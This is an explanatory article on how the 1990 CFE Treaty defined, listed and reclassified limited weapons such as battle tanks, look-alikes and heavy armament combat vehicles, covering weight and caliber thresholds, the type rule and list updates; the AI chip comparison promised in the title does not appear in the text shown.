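# How the CFE Treaty defined and reclassified limited weapons, with a comparison to AI chip thresholds

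## What the treaty limited and why definitions mattered

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, set ceilings on five kinds of heavy weapon between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on November 19, 1990. It entered into force on November 9, 1992, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the official British edition of the text. By then the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Soviet Union had broken up. The Soviet Union's successor states took over its share of the permitted weapons, and after Czechoslovakia split in 1993 the treaty had 30 parties.

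The signatories wrote in the preamble that they wanted a stable balance of forces at lower levels, without the large disparities of the Cold War. They also wanted, "as a matter of high priority," to remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. The disparities mostly favored the Soviet Union. President George H. W. Bush wrote in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), submitting the treaty to the US Senate, that the reductions would end a Soviet numerical advantage more than 40 years old.

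Earlier talks in Vienna had tried for about 15 years to limit troop numbers and ended in February 1989 without a workable agreement. The CFE negotiators, who started the next month, counted hardware instead and left personnel for later. But counting hardware is also difficult, because two governments can disagree about whether the same tracked vehicle with a gun on top is a tank.

The main ceilings stand in Articles IV and VI of the treaty, which FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, hosts online:

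| Category | Ceiling for each group of states | Of which in active units | Ceiling for any single state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

The two groups were the NATO and Warsaw Pact signatories, and each had 40 months from entry into force to meet its ceilings. Ground weapons above the active-unit figure had to stay in fenced storage sites. Further limits by zone kept either group from massing ground weapons in central Europe or on its flanks. The last column shows the limit under the "sufficiency rule", which barred any state from holding more than about a third of the two groups' combined total (a third of 40,000 tanks is 13,333). The White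 House told the Senate that, in practice, this rule affected only the Soviet Union.

The treaty also set two lower limits within the 30,000 allowed for armored combat vehicles. No more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles, and no more than 1,500 of those could be heavy armament combat vehicles. A heavy armament combat vehicle was an armored vehicle that weighed at least 6.0 metric tons, had a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, and was neither a tank nor a troop carrier. A government therefore had to classify its armored vehicles by type as well as count them.

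The parties had destroyed some 60,000 heavy weapons by the mid-1990s, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025).

As of December 2026 the treaty is still legally in force, but few states apply it. Russia suspended it on December 12, 2007, despite objections that the text has no provision for suspension, and withdrew on November 7, 2023. All 22 NATO members among the parties have since suspended it, as have Georgia, Moldova, Belarus and, in December 2025, Kazakhstan. The depositary's register, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, gives these dates and lists no suspension by Armenia or Azerbaijan. In September 2026 Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky suspended a 1996 side agreement on the flank zones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under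 Treaty on Conventional Armaments*. Three days later he sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty itself, as the Ukrainian columnist Вишневський (2026) reported in *Не минуло й трьох років. Чому Україна тільки зараз виходить із договору*. The German Federal Foreign Office holds that suspension is not termination and that the parties could in principle revive the treaty if Russia changed course. That looks unlikely, because the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna has ruled out conventional arms talks with the West until the two sides address the root causes of the present crisis. His position appears in Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026), a Russian state media report of December 5.

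### Limited by the treaty, or only subject to it

Article II distinguishes equipment "limited by the Treaty" from equipment "subject to the Treaty". The first term covers the five categories in the table, which count against a ceiling. The second covers those five plus primary trainer aircraft, unarmed trainer aircraft, combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters, armored bridge-layers and two types of "look-alike". A look-alike is a vehicle that is built on a troop carrier's chassis and resembles a troop carrier, but cannot carry an infantry squad and has no gun of 20 mm or more.

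States had to report equipment in the wider class to one another, and inspectors could check it, but most of the types added by the wider class had no ceiling. Bridge-layers were not one of the five limited categories, but Article XI separately capped each group at 740 in active units and required any surplus to be stored.

The duty to report uncounted equipment makes sense because some of it was very close to equipment that was counted. An unarmed trainer might be a former combat-capable aircraft with its weapon components removed, and a look-alike might differ from a troop carrier only inside the hull. Without data on the uncounted vehicles, an inspector who found a row of them would have had little to compare them with.

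Which side of the line a vehicle fell on had a direct price, because it fed into a state's reduction liability, the number of weapons in each category that the state had to eliminate within the 40 months. Article VIII contains the formula:

*reduction liability ≥ (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is greater) − (the state's notified maximum level)*

A state's notified maximum level was its share of its group's ceiling. Ukraine, for example, received a maximum level of 5,050 armored combat vehicles when the Soviet successor states divided the Soviet share in 1992, according to Militarnyi. Suppose a state with that limit owns 6,000 vehicles that everyone agrees are armored combat vehicles, and 400 more that might be either troop carriers or look-alikes (these holdings are invented).

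- If the 400 are troop carriers, the state must eliminate at least 6,400 − 5,050 = 1,350 vehicles.
- If the 400 are look-alikes, it must eliminate at least 6,000 − 5,050 = 950.

The army owns the same vehicles in both cases, but depending on how one definition is read, its obligation changes by 400 vehicles, or about 30 percent of the larger figure.

Other parts of Article VIII made it hard for a state to lower its reduction liability later. The liability was based on the larger of the state's holdings at signature and at entry into force, so moving vehicles out of the area between those dates did not reduce it. A state that later revised its liability downward had to show that other members of its group were raising their holdings within their permitted levels, or taking on an equal amount of extra reductions. States also had to complete a quarter of their required reductions within 16 months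 and 60 percent within 28.

A state could not meet its reduction liability by simply setting surplus weapons aside. It generally had to destroy them, though the treaty allowed some alternatives, such as putting them on static display, using them as ground targets, or converting certain vehicles to civilian use. Two of the alternatives depended on definitions. A state could remove certain trainer aircraft from the count by reclassifying them as unarmed trainers, and multi-purpose attack helicopters by recategorizing them as combat support helicopters. Whether a weapon counted also sometimes depended on who held it, since the ceilings did not cover everything held by internal security forces.

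### Definitions in layers

The treaty's definition of a battle tank has three layers. The top layer describes a tank's features and role. A tank is a self-propelled armored fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at armored and other targets. It has high cross-country mobility and strong protection, is not mainly meant to transport troops, and serves as the principal weapon of tank formations.

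To count as a battle tank, a vehicle must also be tracked, weigh at least 16.5 metric tons unladen, and carry a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn through 360 degrees. Unladen weight excludes ammunition, fuel, removable reactive armor, tools, removable snorkeling gear and the crew, so a state could not get a vehicle under the weight threshold by emptying its fuel tanks.

The third layer covers future vehicles. Any wheeled armored fighting vehicle that enters service and meets all the other criteria also counts as a battle tank. The negotiators had in mind the Italian Centauro, which was then under development. They had agreed to treat it as a tank once the Italian forces had it in service.

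The definition of artillery is built the same way. The general description covers large-caliber systems that engage ground targets mainly by indirect fire, which means lobbing shells or rockets at targets the crew usually cannot see. The technical layer lists guns, howitzers, gun-howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers with a caliber of 100 mm and above. Any future large-caliber direct-fire weapon with an effective secondary capacity for indirect fire would also count as artillery. The White House explained that this last clause was meant to keep states from circumventing the treaty by developing new antitank or antiaircraft guns that could double as howitzers.

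The administration's article-by-article analysis, which went to the Senate with the president's letter, calls the tank definition "hierarchical", meaning that the general description takes precedence over the numbers if they conflict. The drafters wanted a procedure for dealing with weapons that did not exist in 1990. The analysis gives the example of a state fielding a new armored vehicle that does a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more capable than the guns of the day. The vehicle would not meet the measurements for a tank, but it "might very well be deemed" one under the general description, and the parties could then agree to change the measurements to include it.

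This is a sensible design, but the treaty's text gives it little support. No sentence states the order of precedence. The American argument relies on layout, because the paragraph with the measurements is indented beneath the general description, as it still is in the UK Foreign Office edition. A government with a new 60 mm vehicle could have replied that the indented paragraph opens with the statement that battle tanks "are" tracked vehicles of a certain weight and gun size, so anything lighter or with a smaller gun is not a battle tank. The analysis was also one government's explanation to its own legislature, and the other 21 signatories had not signed it.

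It hardly mattered for the weapons of 1990 whether the treaty's measurements or its list of named tanks took precedence. The negotiators had worked out the measurements to decide which existing vehicles belonged on the list, and every tank on it met them. Precedence would matter only for later designs.

The general description did not always determine what the treaty limited, either. The White House read the definition of armored combat vehicles in the same hierarchical way, with a broad description (self-propelled, armored, able to cross country) above the three subcategories. Look-alikes fit the broad description but escaped the ceilings because the drafters had written a special exception for them.

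The definitions of combat aircraft and attack helicopters included no measurements such as weight or caliber. The treaty defined a combat aircraft as a fixed-wing or variable-geometry aircraft "armed and equipped" to engage targets, or another model or version of such an aircraft that did a different military job, such as reconnaissance. An attack helicopter was one equipped to use guided weapons and fitted with an integrated system for aiming and controlling them. Classification therefore depended on what equipment an aircraft or helicopter had installed and which family of models it came from.

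### The Joint Consultative Group

Doubtful cases went to the Joint Consultative Group, in which every party had a seat. Article XVI tasked the group with resolving ambiguities, differences of interpretation, and questions of compliance and possible circumvention. It held two regular sessions a year and a special session whenever a party asked for one. Any party could put any issue relating to the treaty on the agenda.

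The group decided by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection by any party's representative. This weakens the American theory of the tank definition. If a state fielded the small-gunned vehicle in the example, the others could use the general description to bring the matter before the group and demand an explanation, but the owner could veto any decision to count the vehicle. Whether it was counted would depend on whether the owner accepted their argument, or on how much pressure the others could apply outside the group.

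Changing the 75 mm threshold would probably have been harder still. The group could settle minor administrative or technical improvements by itself, but anything larger required an amendment, which all parties had to approve and then ratify. A new definition of a tank seems unlikely to count as minor, although the 1991 analysis doesn't address this point and refers only to the group changing the criteria by consensus.

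A state that lost such an argument could still raise the matter bilaterally or, as a last resort, withdraw. Article XIX permitted withdrawal on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized a state's supreme interests. The article mentions one such case, in which another party built up tanks, artillery or other weapons that belonged to the five categories but fell outside the treaty's limits, on a scale that obviously threatened the balance of forces.

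Russia stopped taking part in the group in March 2015, eight years before it left the treaty. Much of the group's work had been routine, such as updating the lists of named models as new types entered service. Under Article II those updates did not count as amendments, so no parliament had to ratify them.

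## The list of named models and how it worked with the definitions

The Protocol on Existing Types lists named models by category, covering the types of weapon that existed when the treaty was signed on November 19, 1990. Article I makes the protocol an integral part of the treaty, so the lists are as binding as the definitions. Their purpose was mostly practical. An inspector could classify a T-72 as a battle tank by recognizing the model, without having to weigh it, measure it and judge whether it had high cross-country mobility.

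### Two lists in two unlabeled columns

Section I of the protocol names the types that count against the ceilings. Section II names the types that were only subject to the treaty, meaning that states had to report them but they did not count. Of the uncounted categories, only unarmed trainer aircraft have no list, probably because aircraft were to enter that category through certification, which had not yet begun.

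Each list has two columns without headings. According to the White House's analysis for the Senate (hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists), the left column broadly matches the equipment of the 16 NATO members and the right column that of the six Warsaw Pact members, although the 22 signatories never formally agreed on this. The table below counts the entries in Section I as printed in the UK Foreign Office edition, and counts a type twice if it appears in both columns.

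| Category | Entries, left column | Entries, right column | Which versions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 15 | 9 | All |
| Armored personnel carriers | 32 | 18 | All except named look-alikes |
| Armored infantry fighting vehicles | 9 | 7 | All except named look-alikes |
| Heavy armament combat vehicles | 11 | 4 | All |
| Artillery | more than 50 | more than 50 | All |
| Combat aircraft | 32 | 23 | All |
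| Attack helicopters | 14 | 3 | All, with exceptions in a separate protocol |

The left column includes Soviet designs such as the T-54, T-55 and T-72 tanks. Germany had acquired these from East Germany at unification on October 3, 1990, less than seven weeks before the signing. Since the columns had no headings, a type's classification did not depend on who owned it. The entries for the T-72 therefore did not have to move when Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which all had T-72s, joined NATO in 1999.

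The negotiators built most of the lists from the definitions in Article II, and in places the entries show where a threshold fell. The YPR-765, a tracked troop carrier, is listed as an armored personnel carrier, while the "YPR-765 (25mm)" is listed as an infantry fighting vehicle, because the treaty separated the two categories by whether the vehicle had a cannon of at least 20 mm. The lists separate the British AFV 432 from a version with the Rarden cannon in the same way. The distinction affected the ceilings because infantry fighting vehicles fell under an extra limit of 18,000 that did not apply to personnel carriers.

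Two of the lists in Section II cover primary trainer aircraft and unarmed transport helicopters, which Article II mentions but does not define. The protocol instead describes each category in a phrase above its list. Primary trainers, for instance, are aircraft built for primary flying training, with at most the limited armament needed to teach basic weapon delivery. The White House analysis calls these phrases working definitions. For both categories, a government had to start with the named models to know what the treaty covered.

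### The type rule

A list of every version of every weapon in Europe would have been very long, so the negotiators used the type rule, under which all models and versions of a listed type count as that type. The list of battle tanks therefore has one entry for the American M-60. It covers the M-60A1, the M-60A1 RISE/Passive and the M-60A3, which the White House analysis describes as slightly modified but externally similar.

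The rule also kept armies from avoiding the limits by upgrading and renaming their vehicles. An M-60 with new sights, a new engine and a new designation still counted as an M-60. Without the rule, each upgrade could have reopened the question of whether the vehicle was on the list.

The protocol modifies the standard rule for troop carriers. Every version of a listed personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle counts unless Section II names that version as a look-alike. The standard rule would have counted too many vehicles, because armies used the same hulls for command posts, radio stations and repair vehicles, and the treaty exempted such vehicles from the ceilings if they met the definition of a look-alike.

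For example, Section I lists the BTR-40, a small Soviet wheeled carrier, as an armored personnel carrier, while Section II lists one version, the BTR-40 CP command post, as a look-alike. Every BTR-40 except the CP is therefore counted. According to the White House analysis, this includes any other version that appears to be a look-alike or cannot do a troop carrier's job.

Suppose an army owns 100 BTR-40s (the numbers are invented). Fifty are ordinary troop carriers, 30 are CPs, and the army has stripped the seats from the other 20 and turned them into radio workshops. The workshops meet every part of Article II's definition of a look-alike, but Section II does not name them, so the army must count them along with the troop carriers, for a total of 70. Under the definition alone, it would count only the 50 troop carriers.

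This is harsh on the owner, but it is easy to see why the other side wanted it. If the definition alone had decided, any state could have claimed an exemption for any vehicle with its seats out, and inspectors would have had to look inside each one and argue about what they saw. The modified rule required states to name their exceptions in advance. NATO's members did so at length for the American M113, which has about 20 look-alike entries. (The MT-LB, a Soviet multipurpose vehicle, received a footnote of its own that allowed states to convert it into a look-alike.)

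Read literally, the rules conflict with some entries in the lists. The tank rule has no exceptions, yet Section II lists the "M60 AVLB", a bridge-layer on the M-60's chassis, as equipment outside the ceilings. The rule for personnel carriers counts every version of the YPR-765 as a personnel carrier, apart from the look-alikes, yet the version with the 25 mm cannon is listed as an infantry fighting vehicle. The sensible reading is that a specific entry prevails over a general one, but the protocol does not state this, and Article II leaves "type", "model" and "version" undefined.

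### Photographs and technical data

The parties exchanged photographs and technical data for each listed type so that inspectors would know what it looked like. The exchange took place in Vienna on November 18, 1990, the day before the signing, according to the White House analysis.

A state chose one model or version, called the exemplar, to represent each of its types. It supplied photographs of the exemplar from the side, front and top. It wrote the technical data on the side view and had to label the photographs with all the models and versions they represented. A version needed its own photographs only if its exterior differed significantly from the exemplar's. For look-alikes, the state also had to supply a picture of the interior showing the feature that made the vehicle a look-alike, such as a compartment with no room for a squad.

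An annex required the pictures to be black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimeters, in sharp focus, with the equipment filling at least 80 percent of the frame in one direction. Except for the view from above, the camera had to be level with the equipment and placed along its long axis or at a right angle to it. Each picture had to include a gauge with alternating black and white half-meter sections, so that viewers could estimate the equipment's size.

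These rules made the pictures comparable and made it harder to disguise a vehicle's size with the camera angle. The pictures were still much better for recognizing a vehicle than for testing it against a threshold, partly because they couldn't show its weight. A seven-meter hull that fills 80 percent of an 18-centimeter print appears at about one-fiftieth of its real size. At that scale 75 mm shrinks to 1.5 mm, so nobody could have told a 73 mm gun from a 75 mm one.

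The parties relied on the written data for those figures, and the data they had to provide closely followed the definitions. For a battle tank, states had to give the caliber of the main gun and the unladen weight, the two measured quantities in the definition. For artillery, they gave only the caliber. For combat aircraft and attack helicopters, whose definitions contain no measurements, they gave only a type and a national designation. Inspectors therefore had the least written information about the categories in which classification depended most on installed equipment.

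Under Section IV of the protocol, states that accepted the lists agreed only on the types themselves and the categories of data they had to supply. Each state was responsible only for the accuracy of its own data. The United States could thus agree that the T-72 was a battle tank without endorsing the weight that the Soviet Union gave for it. The weight hardly mattered for a T-72, but it could matter for a vehicle close to a threshold, where the other parties remained free to dispute the figure.

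### Keeping the lists up to date

The protocol also required a state to notify all the others when a new type, or a new version of a listed type, entered service with its armed forces in the area of application. The notice had to include the data and photographs. The parties then had to begin updating the lists within 60 days. They made the updates through the Joint Consultative Group, by consensus and without ratification.

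The duty to notify did not apply to equipment that a state used only for research and development, equipment held by internal security forces, or anything that entered service outside the area of application. The United States could introduce a new tank at home and report nothing until it brought the tank to Europe, and not even then if the tank was in transit for up to seven days. The parties had to start an update within the 60 days, but they had no deadline for finishing it.

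The effect of a late update depended on the vehicle. A new version of a listed tank counted from its first day in service, because the type rule already covered it. An entirely new tank also counted, because Article III applies the ceilings to weapons "as defined in Article II", whether or not the protocol names them, although its owner could dispute that it met the definition. But a new command-post version of a listed troop carrier counted as an ordinary troop carrier until the group agreed to add it to the look-alike list. States therefore had a strong reason to promptly report new versions they wanted to keep out of the count, but much less reason to report new weapons that would count against their ceilings.

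Section IV sets no penalty for failing to report. A state that suspected a failure could ask the other government directly, look for the vehicle during inspections, or put the matter on the agenda of the Joint Consultative Group, where the suspected state could block any decision. Article XXI also allowed any party that believed exceptional circumstances had arisen to request an extraordinary conference, which had to open within 15 days and would normally last no more than three weeks. This stronger step would have made sense only if a state had concealed large numbers of weapons, not over a single missing notification.

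The updating went badly at first. The parties held their first review conference in Vienna in May 1996, three and a half years after the treaty entered into force. Their final document, reproduced in English on the Dutch government's legal portal as Overheid.nl's *Slotdocument inzake de eerste Toetsingsconferentie van het Verdrag inzake Conventionele strijdkrachten* (1996), records that they had not updated the lists since the treaty's conclusion. It gives no reason. The conference told the delegations in the Joint Consultative Group to update the lists, and to consider doing so every year and producing an electronic version in all the official languages.

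The conference also agreed that the group should correct inaccuracies, including by removing types, models and versions that did not meet the treaty's criteria. When the list and a definition conflicted, the parties used the list for daily counting, as the BTR-40 shows. But they used the definitions to judge whether an entry was wrong, and a wrong entry stood until all of them agreed to correct it.

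The final document does not identify the faulty entries, but at least one mistake is visible in the official text. The Soviet Uragan rocket launcher is listed twice, once as the BM-22/27 under its real caliber of 220 mm and once as the "Uragan 9P140" under 280 mm. The mistake was harmless because both figures are far above the 100 mm threshold for artillery. A widely available web copy, the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, contains additional mistakes. It lists the American M107, a 175 mm gun, under 155 mm and the 300 mm Smerch rocket launcher under 280 mm.

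Some disagreements went beyond clerical errors. The annexes to the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation of the Treaty* (1996) list the protocol among the topics discussed, along with the definitions of combat aircraft and bridge-layers. They also refer a question about ambulances to the Joint Consultative Group. Article II exempts ambulances built as armored personnel carriers from both the count and the look-alike category, out of respect for the Geneva Convention, so they were not on any list. The parties wanted more transparency about ambulances built on the chassis of listed vehicles. An unlisted vehicle that looked just like a listed one left a gap in a system that depended on recognition.

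The parties kept the lists when they rewrote much of the treaty in 1999. The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (OSCE, 1999) drops the definition of the two groups of states and replaces the group ceilings with national ones. It leaves the protocol in place and repeats the Joint Consultative Group's duty to update it. It would also have opened the treaty to new members, and a state applying to join would have had to designate its own existing types. The adapted treaty never entered into force. In June 2006, the NATO states still hoped that the next review conference would examine it in operation (NATO, 2006).

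New types still entered the count. The Mastiff, a six-wheeled armored vehicle that the British army bought for Iraq and Afghanistan long after 1990, is not listed in the original protocol. The UK Ministry of Defence (2017), in *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*, counted 72 Mastiffs as armored combat vehicles at the start of 2016 and 222 a year later. This increase was the main reason the British total in that category rose by 11 percent. The additional 150 may have been existing vehicles returning from places such as Afghanistan, because the figures exclude equipment outside the treaty's area of application.

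The British figures are evidence that the UK reported the Mastiff and treated it as limited, but they do not establish that the Joint Consultative Group had added it to the list. The UK did not legally have to wait for the group to list it, because a vehicle that met the definition counted anyway, but the UK had to be willing to apply the definition to its own vehicle.

### What the list did better and worse

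The list's main advantage was that it prevented disputes over how to classify the models it named. The negotiators in Vienna agreed that the T-55 was a battle tank, so no inspector had to weigh one and no owner could argue that an old T-55 no longer had "heavy firepower". The type rule extended this to later upgrades. With only a definition, each government would have classified its own equipment and the others would have had to object case by case, in a body where one objection prevented a decision.

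The list was also a better basis for inspections. An inspector could compare a vehicle with a photograph in a few minutes, and the model's name was usually enough to classify it. The unlisted ambulances show how much inspections depended on the list.

The list's main disadvantage was that it described the armies of 1990, and the parties let more than five years pass without changing it. The definitions partly made up for this because they covered new weapons without requiring agreement on a new entry. But new look-alikes had to be listed to be excluded from the count. The need for consensus made the problem worse, because a single party could delay an addition or correction for reasons unrelated to the vehicle.

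A list is also crude. The converted BTR-40s in the example posed no more threat than the command posts beside them, but they counted because the list didn't name them. That seems acceptable for a rule that inspectors could apply quickly, especially as the owner could ask for a new entry. A more serious weakness is that the protocol doesn't define "type", so it gives no test for when a heavily modified vehicle becomes a new type rather than a version of the old one. This hardly mattered for tanks, since the definition would usually cover the new vehicle too, but for a modified troop carrier it could decide whether the owner needed the other parties' consent to leave the vehicle out of the count.

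Listing models by name worked least well where two machines of the same type could carry different weapons. The Soviet Mi-8 helicopter is on both the list of multi-purpose attack helicopters, which counted toward the treaty's limits, and the list of combat support helicopters, which did not, so inspectors had to check each aircraft's equipment.

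## Battle tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles: weight and gun caliber

An army can add or remove a helicopter's missiles fairly quickly, but it cannot easily change a tank's weight or the size of its gun. The negotiators could therefore classify most armored vehicles by measurement. A battle tank had to have tracks (or wheels, if it was new to service), weigh at least 16.5 metric tons unladen, carry a gun of at least 75 mm that could traverse 360 degrees, and have a main purpose other than carrying troops. A vehicle that failed this test but had a gun of at least 75 mm usually counted as a heavy armament combat vehicle if it weighed at least 6.0 tons and was not a troop carrier. That category did not require tracks or a rotating gun, so it included armored cars, light tanks and old assault guns.

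A state gained little by keeping a new vehicle just under 16.5 tons. The vehicle would still count as a heavy armament combat vehicle, and the state and its allies would have to fit it into an allowance of 1,500 instead of the 20,000 allowed for battle tanks.

### Unladen weight

Both weight thresholds used unladen weight, which excludes the crew, fuel, ammunition, removable reactive armor and similar items. The White House analysis does not explain why, but the likely reason is that most of these change from day to day. Two inspection teams that weighed the same tank a week apart could have gotten different results, depending on how much fuel and ammunition it carried. Leaving them out gave each model one fixed weight, which its owner could report once.

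Reactive armor consists of explosive blocks on the outside of a vehicle that disrupt an incoming warhead. Armies often store the blocks in peacetime and fit them before combat. If the blocks had counted toward a vehicle's weight, one just below the weight threshold could have become a tank when its crew attached them and stopped being one when the crew took them off. The exemption covers only reactive armor, so read literally, it doesn't extend to bolt-on steel plates, even if a crew could remove those just as easily.

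The rule favored owners of vehicles near the threshold, since a vehicle's unladen weight is always lower than its combat weight. The M-24, for example, was an American light tank from World War II with tracks, a rotating turret and a 75 mm gun. It weighed about 18.4 tons loaded, yet the Protocol on Existing Types lists it as a heavy armament combat vehicle. If the entry is correct, its fuel, ammunition, crew and equipment must have weighed at least 1.9 tons, which is plausible but leaves little margin.

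The Norwegian army had rebuilt some of its M-24s with a new engine and a 90 mm gun and called them NM-116s. The protocol lists the NM-116 as a battle tank. Both vehicles had tracks, a rotating turret and a large enough gun, so weight is the only measurement that could have put them in different categories. Adding a few hundred kilograms in the rebuild may have been enough to make an M-24 count as a battle tank.

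### Which criterion decided each case

The table applies the test to five vehicles named in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the protocol. The gun calibers and weights are rounded from commonly published specifications. The weights are for loaded vehicles, so unladen weights would be somewhat lower.

| Vehicle | Wheels or tracks | Gun | Loaded weight | Category in the protocol | Deciding criterion |
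|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-41 (US) | Tracks | 76 mm, turret | 23.5 t | Battle tank | Meets all five |
| PT-76 (Soviet Union) | Tracks | 76 mm, turret | 14 t | Heavy armament combat vehicle | Weight |
| AMX-10RC (France) | Wheels | 105 mm, turret | 16 t | Heavy armament combat vehicle | Wheels |
| JPK-90 (West Germany) | Tracks | 90 mm, in the hull | 27.5 t | Heavy armament combat vehicle | Traverse |
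| Scorpion (UK) | Tracks | 76 mm, turret | 8 t | Heavy armament combat vehicle | Weight |

The American army called the M-41 a light tank, but the treaty had no separate category for light tanks. The M-41 therefore counted as a battle tank, as did the Leopard 2, which weighed more than twice as much. The PT-76 had a gun of the same caliber as the M-41's, but it fell outside the tank category because its designers had kept it light so that it could swim across rivers.

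The JPK-90 was heavier than the M-41 and had a larger gun, but the gun was mounted in the front of the hull and could turn only a few degrees to either side. To aim further, the crew had to turn the whole vehicle. The same criterion excluded some very heavy vehicles. The Soviet ISU-152, a wartime assault gun, weighed about 46 tons, more than a T-72, but counted as a heavy armament combat vehicle.

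The AMX-10RC did not count as a battle tank because it was wheeled and already in service with the French army, and the clause on wheeled tanks covered only new vehicles. It was also slightly too light to qualify. Even if France had later added a ton or two of fixed armor, the AMX-10RC would not have become a tank, because under the type rule every version of a listed vehicle stayed in that vehicle's category.

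Unlike the five vehicles, the Soviet BMP-3 shows how the criterion about carrying troops worked. It had tracks and a 100 mm gun in a rotating turret, and at about 18.7 tons loaded, it was close to the weight threshold. The protocol lists it as an infantry fighting vehicle because it carried a squad of soldiers, which would have put it in that category at any weight.

The Scorpion was well above the 6.0-ton minimum. The French AML-90, an armored car of about 5.5 tons, was below it, and the protocol doesn't mention the vehicle. A state could therefore keep AML-90s outside the ceilings while every Scorpion counted, even though the AML-90's 90 mm gun was larger than the Scorpion's. This makes more sense if the aim was to limit vehicles that could lead an attack than if it was to limit firepower, since such a light armored car has very thin protection.

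### How the negotiators reached the numbers

The two sides settled on a number of tanks before they agreed on what counted as a tank. General Colin Powell later testified to the US Senate that NATO's first proposal would have limited each side to 20,000, and in late May 1989 the Warsaw Pact proposed similar levels. Both facts come from a Senate report on the treaty, excerpted online as FAS's *Inspections and Verification*. That same month, a British member of parliament asked the government how NATO defined a tank. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of the UK Parliament, the minister referred him to a booklet NATO had published the previous November.

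Ten months later, in March 1990, the same minister, Archie Hamilton, said he could not give precise equipment figures because the definitions were still not settled (Hansard, 1990). Under the West's proposed definitions, NATO had about 24,000 tanks, including about 1,250 British ones. NATO would therefore have had to give up about 4,000, and any change in the definition would have changed that number.

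*Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990), written for the US Department of Energy in July 1990, compared the rival drafts. The Warsaw Pact's written definition used no measurements and described a tank as an armored vehicle with high firepower and cross-country mobility that fought mainly with its main gun. In the talks, however, the Pact insisted on counting every combat vehicle of at least 13 tons as a tank, whether tracked or wheeled. NATO came to accept 13 tons for tracked vehicles but wanted 20 tons for wheeled ones.

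| | NATO, early 1990 | Warsaw Pact, early 1990 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on tracks | at least 13 t | at least 13 t | at least 16.5 t |
| Tank on wheels | at least 20 t, new vehicles only | at least 13 t | at least 16.5 t, new vehicles only |
| Tank gun | at least 75 mm, rotating turret | no figure in the draft | at least 75 mm, 360-degree traverse |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | more than 7 t | no such category | at least 6.0 t |
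| Ceiling on these vehicles, per group | 3,000 | none proposed | 1,500 |
| Ceiling on these plus infantry fighting vehicles | 14,000 | opposed by the Soviet Union | 18,000 |

NATO wanted a higher threshold for wheeled vehicles for commercial and military reasons, not technical ones. France and Italy wanted to build wheeled vehicles with large guns, and under the Pact's rule they would have had to destroy a tank for each new vehicle once NATO reached its ceiling. According to Houser, the Pact objected that NATO's scheme would let the West build such vehicles in large numbers. NATO responded by offering to cap heavy armament combat vehicles at 3,000 per group, when it had about 2,000.

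The final treaty went further than that offer. Its ceiling of 1,500 was below the number NATO already had, and lowering the weight threshold from 7 to 6.0 tons could only increase the number of vehicles that counted toward it. The Soviet Union also gained on the combined ceiling, which the treaty raised from the proposed 14,000 to 18,000. It had 19,000 infantry fighting vehicles and had strongly resisted the lower limit.

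Houser finished his report before the two sides agreed on 16.5 tons, and the White House analysis gives the figure without explaining its origin. But 16.5 is halfway between 13 and 20, so the negotiators may have settled on the midpoint and applied it to both tracked and wheeled vehicles. If so, the threshold reflects a compromise more than a judgment about how heavy a vehicle must be to fight as a tank.

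The choice of threshold still affected both sides. With a 13-ton threshold, the French AMX-13, a tracked light tank of about 15 tons, would probably have counted as a tank, and the Soviet PT-76 might have too. With the threshold at 16.5 tons, both were heavy armament combat vehicles. The AMX-10RC would have been a tank under the Pact's rule but not under NATO's, and France got the exclusion it wanted.

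### The Centauro

Italy did less well. According to Army Recognition, the Italian army had asked in early 1984 for a fast wheeled vehicle with NATO's standard 105 mm tank gun. The result was the eight-wheeled Centauro. Defence Blog's *Italian wheeled tank destroyers spotted on Ukrainian front* reports that it weighs roughly 24 tons and that its gun is an Italian version of the British L7. Even if that is the loaded weight, the vehicle is far above 16.5 tons. It would probably have exceeded NATO's proposed 20 tons as well, so the exception NATO had sought partly for Italy's benefit might not have covered it.

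The negotiators agreed to treat the Centauro as a tank once it entered service. Without that agreement, Italy could have argued that the Centauro was too lightly protected to count as one, because the clause on new wheeled tanks covers only vehicles that meet "all the other criteria", which include a high level of self-protection. The Centauro's basic armor stops heavy machine-gun fire from any direction and 25 mm armor-piercing rounds from the front, which is much less than a Leopard 2 can withstand.

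It could also have argued about the vehicle's role, since military sources describe the Centauro differently. Army Recognition calls it a tank destroyer, and FAS, in a separate guide to weapons, calls it a tank. Military Periscope, a defense reference service, classes it as a heavy armored reconnaissance vehicle, but adds that it replaced Italy's M47s, which the treaty lists as battle tanks. A definition based only on role would have been easy to dispute, but nobody could seriously dispute that the gun was 105 mm.

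Published sources do not establish which category Italy reported the Centauro under, or whether any other party objected. A report in either category would have shown whether the vehicle met the tank thresholds, because the protocol required gun caliber and unladen weight for both tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles.

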